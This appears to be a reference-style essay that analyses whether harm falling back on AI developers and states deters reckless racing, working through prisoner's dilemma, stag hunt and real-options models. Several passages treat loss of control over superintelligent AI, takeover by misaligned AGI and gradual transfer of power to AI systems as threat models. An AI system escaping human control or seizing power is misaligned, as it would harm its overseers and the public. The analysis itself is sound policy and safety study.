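# Whether harms that return to the deployer deter reckless AI racing

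## What it means for harm to return to the deployer

Returning harm is the part of a technology's damage that falls on whoever deployed it. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), the idea supports an argument from self-interest. An AI system that can bring down power grids or help someone release a pathogen endangers the firm or state that deploys it, which also needs electricity and whose own people can fall ill. So even an actor who cares about nobody else has a reason to hold the system back until it has dealt with the danger. Unless this self-interest restrains competition between AI developers, the restraint has to come from elsewhere, such as law or treaties.

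Both firms and states are competing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat the recommendation as one sign of a growing American belief that a race with China is already under way. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They list three dangers that a race poses to the racer: a rival may win, the rivalry may lead to war, and humans may lose control of the AI. Loss of control is the clearest case of returning harm because the racer's own system causes the damage, without any action by an enemy.

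In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", that is, slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Leaders of rival American firms voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who recount this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, say the obstacle is that each firm may expect that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Whether returning harm can outweigh that expectation depends on who suffers the harm and on what the rival does.

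### Racers, deployers and kinds of harm

Racing means developing or deploying AI faster than one would if no rival could get ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing more narrowly, so that an actor races only if its decisions about advanced AI serve mainly to reach AGI before others. The broader definition also covers a firm that drops a month of testing to launch a product before a competitor.

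A reckless actor is a developer or state that deploys a system before taking the precautions it would take if it had no rival. One example is a company that sells an AI controller for electricity networks after two weeks of trials, when it would otherwise have run them for six months. Another is a laboratory that opens a biology model to the public before building the user checks it had planned. Neither intends to harm anyone. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside warn in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice, because when many groups hold a dangerous technology, the least cautious of them may determine the outcome for everyone.

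The deployer is the firm or state that decides to put the system into use. Harm from that decision can affect several different parties, as these invented cases show.

| Kind of harm | Infrastructure | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Private harm: falls on the deployer and not on its rivals | An AI agent disables its owner's own data centres | An accident infects staff in the deployer's laboratory and spreads no further |
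| Shared harm: falls on the deployer and its rivals alike | A faulty AI controller blacks out the grid that supplies both competitors | A pathogen spreads worldwide |
| External harm: falls on people other than the deployer | A blackout stops hospital equipment in a region where the deployer has no business | An outbreak kills people in a distant country |
| Returning harm: the deployer's own part of the damage | The computing time and revenue that the deployer loses | Illness and death among the deployer's own staff or citizens |

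These categories overlap. Returning harm includes all private harm and the deployer's portion of any shared harm, while the rival's portion is external to the deployer. How much harm returns also depends heavily on whether the deployer is a firm or a state. If an American company's system blacks out Ohio, the United States suffers nearly all of the damage, but most of it is external to the company.

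Biological harm is more likely to be shared than harm from a grid failure, which usually stays within a limited area. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of omicron, a variant of the COVID-19 virus. About a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans had caught it 100 days after scientists first detected and sequenced it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, names destabilised infrastructure and new weapons of mass destruction among the risks of AGI, and its model uses a single value for harm, which applies equally to both competing countries.

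In other models, the harm is private. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), a player who skips safety steps may suffer a personal disaster and lose its accumulated payoffs, and a player who takes precautions half of the time runs that risk half of the time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar structure. Unsafe play earns more than safe play in every round, whatever the other player does. Over the whole race, two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each, and two who never do can expect 68 each before allowing for the probability of private disaster. These figures imply that once that probability passes about 13 percent, the two unsafe players would each have done better if both had played safe.

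Loss of control over a superintelligent system threatens both the developer and its rival, so the harm isn't private. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call it a "public cost" for this reason. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bases his whole argument on the difference between a failure that harms only the player who fails and one that harms all players.

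A selfish deployer considers harm to others only if someone penalizes it for that harm. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on them, so each firm loses as much from a disaster that only closes the industry as from one that also kills a million people. They add that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society.

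### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The usual argument for racing is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950 and Albert Tucker later named. Two suspects, questioned separately, can each stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray.

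Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adapt the game to AI to set out the pro-racing view, which they then reject. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Mutual racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. A promise to hold back does little here, because each side gains by breaking it even when sure that the other will keep it.

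In a stag hunt, the promise is worth something. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls this game a "trust dilemma" and argues that a race to superintelligence has this form because racing is so dangerous for the racers themselves. The payoffs below are from that paper, arranged so that A's number again comes first.

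| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does far better by holding back if its rival holds back (10 against 2), but it still prefers to race if its rival races (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both sides prefer the first. However, a state that is willing to hold back may race because it cannot tell whether the other state is holding back too, which is why Katzke and Futerman put so much weight on ways of verifying an agreement.

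Harm that returns to the deployer can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. This happens in the earlier example if racing by either side, or by both, brings an expected shared harm of 3 to each. Racing against a restrained rival then yields 1, less than the 3 from joint restraint. But if B races, A suffers the harm whatever it does, so it races and gets −1 rather than hold back and get −3. If the same harm is private and strikes only those who race, racing against a restrained rival still yields 1, but against a racing rival A gets −1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Restraint is then the better choice whatever B does. Harm of a given size therefore gives a much firmer reason for restraint when only the racer suffers it. The example assumes that a second racer adds no further danger. If two racers are more dangerous than one, shared harm deters more than it does here.

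### When restraint pays

One inequality captures most of what the argument turns on. For a selfish actor, restraint pays when

p × H > q × V

Here p is the added risk, or how much the actor's own choice to race raises the probability of disaster, given what its rivals will do. H is the actor's own loss if disaster strikes, so it includes returning harm but not external harm. On the other side of the inequality, q is how much racing raises the actor's chance of winning, and V is how much more winning is worth to the actor than losing, a simple measure of first-mover advantage. The inequality is an illustration that leaves out a great deal. For example, it treats the race as a single decision and measures the loss of a city and the loss of a market on the same scale.

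Suppose V is 100 and racing raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, so q is 0.2 and the expected gain from racing is 20. None of these figures is an estimate.

| Situation | p | H | Expected loss (p × H) | Expected gain (q × V) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing adds real danger, and the actor would suffer badly | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | Hold back |
| Racing adds the same danger, but most of the damage falls on others | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 20 | Race |
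| The actor would suffer badly, but a rival would deploy anyway | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | Race |

If the added risk, p, is 0.05, restraint is in the deployer's interest only when its own loss, H, exceeds 400. If H is 1,000, p has to exceed 2 percentage points. The prospect of an enormous disaster can therefore fail to deter a deployer, either because the deployer would bear little of the harm or because its restraint would do little to prevent the disaster.

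Abraham and colleagues derive a condition of the same form more formally. In their model, A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first, B is the payoff to the other country, and c is the harm each suffers if either accelerates. Two countries that proceed at the same pace each have an even chance of being first, while a cautious country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, for an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game structured like a stag hunt. An x of 0.3 and a gap of 100 between A and B reproduce the gain of 20 above, with c in place of p × H. If one country has already accelerated, however, both suffer c whatever the other does, so the other accelerates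 too because doing so adds no risk.

The third row of the table corresponds to an objection that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise against their own case, that joining in when an opponent is racing adds only slightly to the danger because most of it already exists. They reply that no actor is ever certain that its opponent will race no matter what, and they take no stand on what an actor with that certainty should do.

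V can also represent an outcome the actor fears. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, ending in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which it considers equally bad. In terms of the inequality, H and V are roughly equal and q is twice p, so the state builds, and its fear of losing control gives it no reason to wait.

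*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the threat of sabotage by rivals as a way to discourage bids for superintelligence. This kind of deterrence differs from harm that returns to the deployer because someone has to carry out the sabotage.

Writers on returning harm hold three positions. The first is that a large enough shared harm makes restraint the selfish choice, which Roussel and colleagues argue is true for states. The second is Tan's view that a harm that strikes winner and loser alike cancels out of the decision whether to deploy or wait, however large it is. The third is that fear of a shared harm speeds the race, because an actor who expects a rival's system to ruin or subjugate it would rather take its chances with its own system. Tan's model also supplies an argument for this third position.

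## The case that shared harm restrains racers

Proponents argue that shared harm restrains racers even though states are selfish and winning is valuable. The simplest version of this argument is the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which joint restraint becomes stable once the shared harm outweighs the expected gain from getting ahead.

### How a larger harm changes the game

Each country chooses once between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. A and B are again the payoffs for coming first and second, c is the shared harm if either country accelerates, and x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating one. The table gives the expected payoff to the country choosing the row.

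| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Subtracting the upper entry from the lower one in each column gives the gain from accelerating. Against a restrained rival, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, which turns negative once the harm c is large enough. Against an accelerating rival, it is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive because c cancels out.

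In an invented example where A is 120, B is 20 and x is 0.3, accelerating against a restrained rival is worth 20 before any harm. With a harm of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

| Harm of 10 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 70, 70 | 40, 80 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 80, 40 | 60, 60 |

Country 1 prefers a payoff of 80 to one of 70 if its rival is restrained, and a payoff of 60 to one of 40 if it isn't. With a harm of 30 and everything else unchanged, the game is a stag hunt.

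| Harm of 30 | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 70, 70 | 20, 60 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 60, 20 | 40, 40 |

Accelerating against a restrained rival now yields 60, less than the 70 from joint restraint, so neither country has a reason to break a promise it expects the other to keep.

The argument also applies to harms short of extinction. Abraham and colleagues let c stand for the misuse of AI to make weapons, the loss of control over a system, or instability between great powers, and the same algebra would apply to a series of blackouts. In the model, a survivable harm deters racing if it is larger than the gain from moving first. They add that small accidents could also matter in a way the model leaves out, by causing a public backlash that stalls a country's programme and shrinks the advantage of going fast.

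In a second version of the model, the countries keep working until AGI arrives and earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Restraint can then survive even when the harm is too small to produce a stag hunt. Suppose the harm is 10 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. If both countries have committed to one pace throughout, joint restraint holds as long as careful work earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating against a careful rival would. But faster developers may well earn more in the meantime, and the interim returns would then strengthen the temptation to accelerate.

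Another RAND paper on the United States and China, Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a preemptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous capabilities. This version of the argument doesn't depend on one final disaster. The cooperation it supports is nonproliferation (keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading), which is narrower than a halt to development.

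### Why the prize may carry the danger

These models show that a large enough harm changes the game, but not that an AI race would cause that much harm. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing itself implies a large harm. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed state. It also assumes that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and derive three dangers from them: war, loss of control, and the concentration of power at home.

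War becomes more likely because a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the leading project's data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. The leader could avoid an attack if its rival had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman think the project would be too large to hide. The rival might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but in a race that close the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Specialists disagree about this danger. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could strengthen strategic stability.

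Loss of control follows more directly from the assumption of decisive advantage. A system that can overpower any army can also overpower its owner's. It would also have to improve very quickly, because rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. Rapid improvement leaves little time to work out how to control the system, and methods that worked on weaker versions may fail on stronger ones. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how probable loss of control is, arguing only that a decisive advantage makes it more likely and more destructive.

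Even a system that obeyed its owners would give the few people controlling it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end the liberal democracy the race was supposed to protect.

Loss of control is the only one of these dangers that closely fits the idea of shared harm, since it comes from the racer's own system and threatens every state, whereas war requires a rival to decide to attack. Concentrated power harms the country but benefits whoever holds it, so it is a weak deterrent if those people also decide whether to race. It should worry a government that already rules without democratic checks even less. All three dangers concern a state's survival or political order, so the argument gives no reason to delay a system whose worst accident would be a week-long blackout. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but limited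 military advantage can also reject the argument at its first step.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also start from assumptions that favour racing, but then question whether the winner would dominate. They revise the prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint was worth 3 to each side, joint racing 2, and racing alone 4. They first lower the value of joint racing from 2 to 1, citing five dangers: takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of AGI that works as intended, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Technical work on alignment would directly remove only the first. Addressing the others also requires laws, agreements and institutions, which take more time than a race allows.

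They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. AI may improve in many small steps, so that an actor would need a lead of, say, fifteen steps to dominate a rival. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because a follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, steal that model, or sabotage the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, where the fifth would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. If AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, a large gap could open before others caught up, but that is also when humans would be most likely to lose control.

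| Revised payoffs | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that racing no longer dominates, because A does equally well by racing or holding back if B holds back. This tie is a weak basis for restraint, because A still does better by racing if B races, so any doubt that B will hold back makes racing the better choice. However, their reasons support a stronger conclusion than their table does. A state that races alone also cuts corners and runs some of the same five risks, yet they reduce the payoff only where both race. If the lone racer's payoff also fell, even to 2.5, the game would be a stag hunt.

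In this argument, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 100 million people or does comparable moral damage, so a single ordinary accident doesn't qualify. Smaller harms count only as part of a series that wears down a society's ability to recover.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, makes a plainer version of the argument in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She argues that developers are plainly hurrying, but that hurrying may be a mistake on their own terms. She compares them to rival cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the contents first, when nobody knows whether a horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers. One city pulling in a horse doesn't make it wise for another to do the same. Grace thinks it matters whether hurrying is good for developers because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others,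 and to dismiss coordination with rivals who seem bound to go on.

Grace uses the horses as an image for loss of control, and she doesn't estimate how many hold soldiers. In her earlier TIME article, she comes closer to identifying what would settle the matter. The best speed for a selfish developer depends partly on how much safety it gains by slowing down, how much its caution protects everyone else, how bad it is to come second, and how the others respond. Grace describes a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because he trusts himself to do it more carefully than Bob. A developer that considers only its rival's recklessness will likewise overlook its own contribution to the danger.

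### Restraint against a rival that races

In the RAND model, no harm is large enough to make a country hold back from a race that its rival has joined. Roussel and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion, because in their model the danger depends on which state wins. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, while a winner that paused to make its system safe has no such risk. A state that pauses may still come first, so pausing keeps a safe outcome possible.

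Their formulas give the following probabilities for two equally capable states when a small advantage in capability largely decides the race.

| Rival's choice | State's choice | Chance that the state comes first | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50% | 0% |
| Pause | Race | 82% | 12% |
| Race | Pause | 18% | 12% |
| Race | Race | 50% | 15% |

Racing adds about 12 percentage points of risk against a rival that pauses but less than 3 against one that races, so the harm must be much greater to make restraint worthwhile against a racing rival. Roussel and colleagues measure the harm against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. If the loser of a safe race gets nothing, restraint is worthwhile against a pausing rival once the harm exceeds about 1.6, and against a racing rival once it exceeds about 8.9. Between those figures, the two states are in a stag hunt.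 Above 8.9, each prefers to pause whatever the other does, and joint restraint is the only stable outcome.

Both thresholds fall if the prize is smaller or the outcome less predictable. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the loser gets nothing and the model's measure of technological uncertainty doubles, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to help a racer win.

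When one state is ahead, shared harm can restrain the leader while the laggard keeps racing. The leader is likely to win anyway, so it gains little by taking risks, but the laggard may see recklessness as its only chance. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". It is a problem for the view that shared harm restrains both states, since the less capable state would be the one to build the system without precautions.

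The claim that a state should pause even when its rival races also depends on how "pause" is defined. In the model, a pausing state gives up speed but can still win with a safe system. If it stopped work altogether and had no chance of winning, the danger from a racing rival would be 15 percent whatever the state did. The harm would then not affect the state's choice, as in the RAND model. So the stronger result supports slower, more careful development better than a one-sided halt.

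Roussel and colleagues deal only with uncontrolled superintelligence, and they don't claim that governments already consider the harm large enough to restrain them. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on their model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

### Trust and verification

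Most of these arguments lead to a stag hunt, a game with two stable outcomes, which here are joint restraint and joint racing. In the RAND example with a harm of 30, each country gets 70 if both show restraint and 40 if both race, so both prefer restraint. But if both are already racing, a country that slows down alone gets only 20. Returning harm therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't ensure it. A larger harm doesn't solve this, because it makes joint racing worse for both countries but no less stable.

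People who hold this view answer that the greater the harm, the less a country needs to trust its rival in order to hold back. In the same example, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than 20 divided by the harm. That threshold is two-thirds when the harm is 30 and 10 percent when the harm is 200. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about their own game, in which restraint is the better choice once the chance that the rival will hold back exceeds one in nine. They conclude that inspection could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

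A government gains by cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, so inspectors have to catch nearly every violation. In a stag hunt, both governments would rather comply, and the inspectors' main task is to reassure each that the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman doubt that public promises alone could provide that reassurance, because no realistic penalty for breaking one would outweigh a threat to a state's survival.

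The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite this finding but think a ban on superintelligence would suffer less from the problem. With current methods, a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that rivals can observe from outside, and a state could keep these separate from its military computers. Whistleblowers, independent auditors and controls built into chips would provide further evidence. They acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power.

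They expect arms control to fail for AI in general, because civilian and military systems look alike and both will be in use throughout the economy. Their answer is therefore of limited use for survivable harms. A faulty grid controller or a biology model released without safeguards is much closer to ordinary commercial AI than to a giant superintelligence project. Even if such harms were severe enough to create a stag hunt, governments would find it much harder to check that a rival was taking precautions.

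The two sides also have to agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume they do, and list differing perceptions among the limits of their model. Suppose one government in their example puts the harm at 30 and the other puts it at 10. The second accelerates whatever its rival does, and the first, if it knows this, accelerates too. Inspecting data centres would not help, because the governments sincerely disagree about the risk.

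Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that coordination needs fewer formal arrangements than people suggest. Grace's example is that the world needs no treaty against eating sand, because almost everyone can see that eating it is a bad idea. The comparison works if building the AI system would be bad for its builder whatever anyone else did. But in a stag hunt, a government that fully understands the danger may still race because it doubts that its rival will hold back.

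Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racers partly create such doubts themselves. A state that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join, so the belief that a race is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. They wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, citing modest government investment, the movement of researchers between leading laboratories and countries, and the open release of many advanced models. Tan answers in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are already accelerating despite acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. If he is right and the game is a stag hunt, both are already in the worse of its two stable outcomes, where neither gains by slowing down alone.

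## The case that shared harm cancels out of the decision

In the RAND model, the shared harm does not affect a country's choice once its rival has accelerated. Tan, a finance researcher, centres his theory on that situation. In his model, revised in May 2026, two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly all the benefit, and a failed deployment ruins them both. He concludes that the size of the ruin does not affect when a state deploys.

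Tan starts from the economics of real options, which treats an opportunity to invest as a financial option. A firm that waits keeps its choice open and may learn something that saves it from an expensive mistake, so waiting is worth more when the outcome is uncertain. Competition reduces that value, because a rival may take the market in the meantime. In the standard models, a firm that invests and fails loses only the money it put in. Tan adds a disaster that harms both sides. A state that waits avoids the cost of deployment but still risks the disaster, because its rival may deploy and fail.

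### What the leader and the follower receive

The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Five quantities determine what they receive.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | The economic value of a working AGI | 60 |
| π | The probability that the AGI is aligned, so that it works as its makers intend | 0.5 |
| D | The loss to each state if the AGI is misaligned, in money terms | 100 or 1,000 |
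| I | The leader's cost of deploying, which it can't recover | 10 |
| S | The share of V that goes to the follower | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but Tan does expect S to be close to zero because he thinks the first state to have AGI will dominate the other militarily and economically.

The probability π rises with safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Tan's formula is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time the research takes and λ is how fast it yields results. If λ is 0.35 a year, two years of research bring π to about 0.5, and a third year brings it to 0.65. V also fluctuates at random in the model, but Tan notes that this doesn't affect his results, which come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment.

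The leader's expected payoff is

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The leader gets its share of V if the AGI is aligned, loses D if it isn't, and pays I either way. The follower gets the remaining share and doesn't pay I because it doesn't deploy. The ruin term, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs because the disaster is global.

When D is 100, the leader's expected payoff is 30 − 50 − 10 = −30 and the follower's is −50. When D is 1,000, the expected payoffs are −480 and −500. Both states expect to lose far more when D is larger, but leading is better by 20 in either case.

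### The preemption and survival thresholds

A state would rather lead than follow when L is greater than F. To find the value of AGI at which it is indifferent, Tan sets the two payoffs equal:

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I = SπV − (1 − π)D

The ruin term is the same on both sides, so it drops out. Solving for V gives the preemption threshold:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Tan calls the disappearance of D the "cancellation effect". The threshold still depends on the cost of deploying, the chance of success and the follower's share. If the follower received half of V, for instance, no value of V would make a state want to go first.

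He then asks when deployment is worthwhile in itself, so that the leader can expect a gain. Setting L equal to zero gives the survival threshold:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

This threshold does contain D. A more destructive failure requires a more valuable AGI to justify the gamble.

| Loss from misalignment (D) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |

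Tan's "suicide region" lies between the two thresholds, where AGI is valuable enough that a state would rather lead than follow, but not enough for leading to bring a net gain. An AGI worth 60 is in this region in both rows. Even above the survival threshold, deployment can cause the two states a combined loss, because the leader ignores its rival's loss. Tan calculates that a planner who counted both states' losses would wait to deploy until AGI was worth 220 in the first row and 2,020 in the second.

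The suicide region widens as D grows, from 100 to 1,000 in the example. Tan writes its width as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold and says this difference increases with D. Under his own formulas, it decreases, because the survival threshold is larger and is the only one that rises. The width should be the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, but this slip in notation doesn't affect his argument.

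A wider region doesn't mean more deployment, however, because in either row a state that expects its rival to deploy goes ahead once V passes 20. In this part of the model, a larger shared harm D doesn't speed up the race, but it turns deployments that would have been profitable into deployments at an expected loss.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms in a different way. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Racing at an expected loss is therefore not unique to Tan's set-up.

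Tan's real-world evidence, the American and Chinese acceleration of 2024 and 2025, is weaker. The cancellation effect could explain it, but the governments could also have disbelieved the warnings or thought AGI valuable enough to clear the survival threshold.

### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

Tan presents his result as the opposite of mutually assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers leave each other alone because each could retaliate after an attack. He reuses the leader's payoff with π as the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can respond. A state that doesn't strike survives, so he gives waiting a value of about zero. The threshold for striking is then

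V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With the numbers above, a state strikes only if victory is worth more than 120 when D is 100, and more than 1,020 when D is 1,000, so the harm deters a strike. Tan argues that in the AGI race, by contrast, nobody can retaliate against a leader whose system works, and waiting gives no protection against a leader whose system fails. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which makes this case for general readers, describes mutual destruction as a baseline condition of the AI race that no longer deters anyone.

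The nuclear threshold is identical to the survival threshold when S is zero, so the contrast between the nuclear and AGI cases comes entirely from the value Tan gives to waiting. He compares a nuclear strike with a peace in which neither side strikes, but he compares deploying AGI with a future in which the rival deploys it.

A nuclear power that expects an attack also faces the harsher comparison. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a nuclear game. If neither side strikes, both get 0, and a side that strikes a peaceful rival gets −2 because the rival retaliates. But if the rival is going to strike, a side gets −4 if it also strikes and −5 if it holds back, since striking may destroy some of the enemy's weapons. This game is a stag hunt, in which fear of the other side can start a war that neither wants.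 Nuclear peace therefore also depends on each side expecting the other to hold back, and the AGI race may differ from it less than Tan suggests.

### Why Tan expects warning shots to fail

A warning shot is a serious but survivable AI disaster that shows a larger one to be possible. In Tan's three examples, a trading system told only to maximise returns sets off a financial crash, a system that balances the load on a power grid cuts power to hospitals, and a group uses openly available models to make a new pathogen. Some people expect an event like this to push governments to cooperate on AI, as Chernobyl did on nuclear power.

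Tan doubts that a warning shot would slow the race. It might persuade both states that the shared harm, D, is larger than they had thought, but D does not appear in the preemption threshold, so each would still rather lead than follow. He thinks a warning shot would matter if it led governments to impose liability on deployers or make the winner share the prize. It could also speed up the race if each state believed itself more careful than its rival.

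This reasoning covers only what states learn from a disaster about the size of the harm. A disaster is also evidence about π, the chance of a safe deployment, which does appear in the preemption threshold. If a grid failure lowered both states' estimate of π from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold in the example would double from 20 to 40. States would hold back for longer because they would be less likely to win anything, even though the shared loss would still cancel. Tan writes that warning shots would confirm a "non-zero probability of ruin", which in his notation is a fact about π.

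The effect may be small when the prize is large. If AGI is worth 1,000 and costs 10 to deploy, π would have to fall below 1 percent before a state would prefer to follow. A warning shot could therefore slow a race for a modest advantage much more easily than a race for global dominance.

### The missing comparison with joint waiting

Setting L equal to F shows whether a state should lead or follow if somebody is about to deploy, but not whether anyone should deploy at all. If both states wait, neither incurs I or risks D, and each gets roughly zero, the same value Tan gives to waiting in the nuclear standoff. Joint waiting is therefore better than leading whenever L is negative, which is true throughout the suicide region.

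The table reconstructs the full game from Tan's payoffs, using an AGI worth 60 and a D of 100. It adds the assumption that if both states try to deploy, each has an even chance of being the leader, so each can expect the average of −30 and −50. A's payoff comes first.

| D = 100 | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −50, −30 |
| **A deploys** | −30, −50 | −40, −40 |

If B deploys, A does better by deploying too (−40 rather than −50), which is the case Tan analyses. If B waits, A does better by waiting (0 rather than −30). The game is a stag hunt, and joint restraint is one of its stable outcomes.

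The size of the harm matters again in this larger game. When D is 1,000, a state that breaks joint restraint can expect −480, compared with −30 when D is 100, while deploying against a rival that deploys still gains only 10. As in the RAND model, the larger harm lowers the trust a state needs. When D is 100, a state does better by waiting if it thinks the chance that its rival will also wait is above 25 percent. When D is 1,000, that threshold falls to about 2 percent. These figures depend on the assumption about simultaneous deployment, but a larger harm would lower the threshold even without it.

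*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the same structure in a more general model. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. These thresholds don't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because nobody loses when both sides wait. But the worse losing is, the more a state must trust its rival to wait, because a state that waits alone may lose.

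None of this helps when V is above the survival threshold. If D is 100 and AGI is worth 200, a state can expect 40 from deploying alone and zero from joint waiting. It also does better by deploying if its rival deploys. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and shared harm deters neither state even though both would be better off if both waited.

### Whether the rival's deployment is a given

Tan answers that states can no longer wait jointly. He reads the RAND model as describing the choice before a race begins, whereas his own describes a race already under way. At that stage, he treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". A state that waits can then expect either to lose its independence if the rival succeeds or to share in the ruin if the rival fails.

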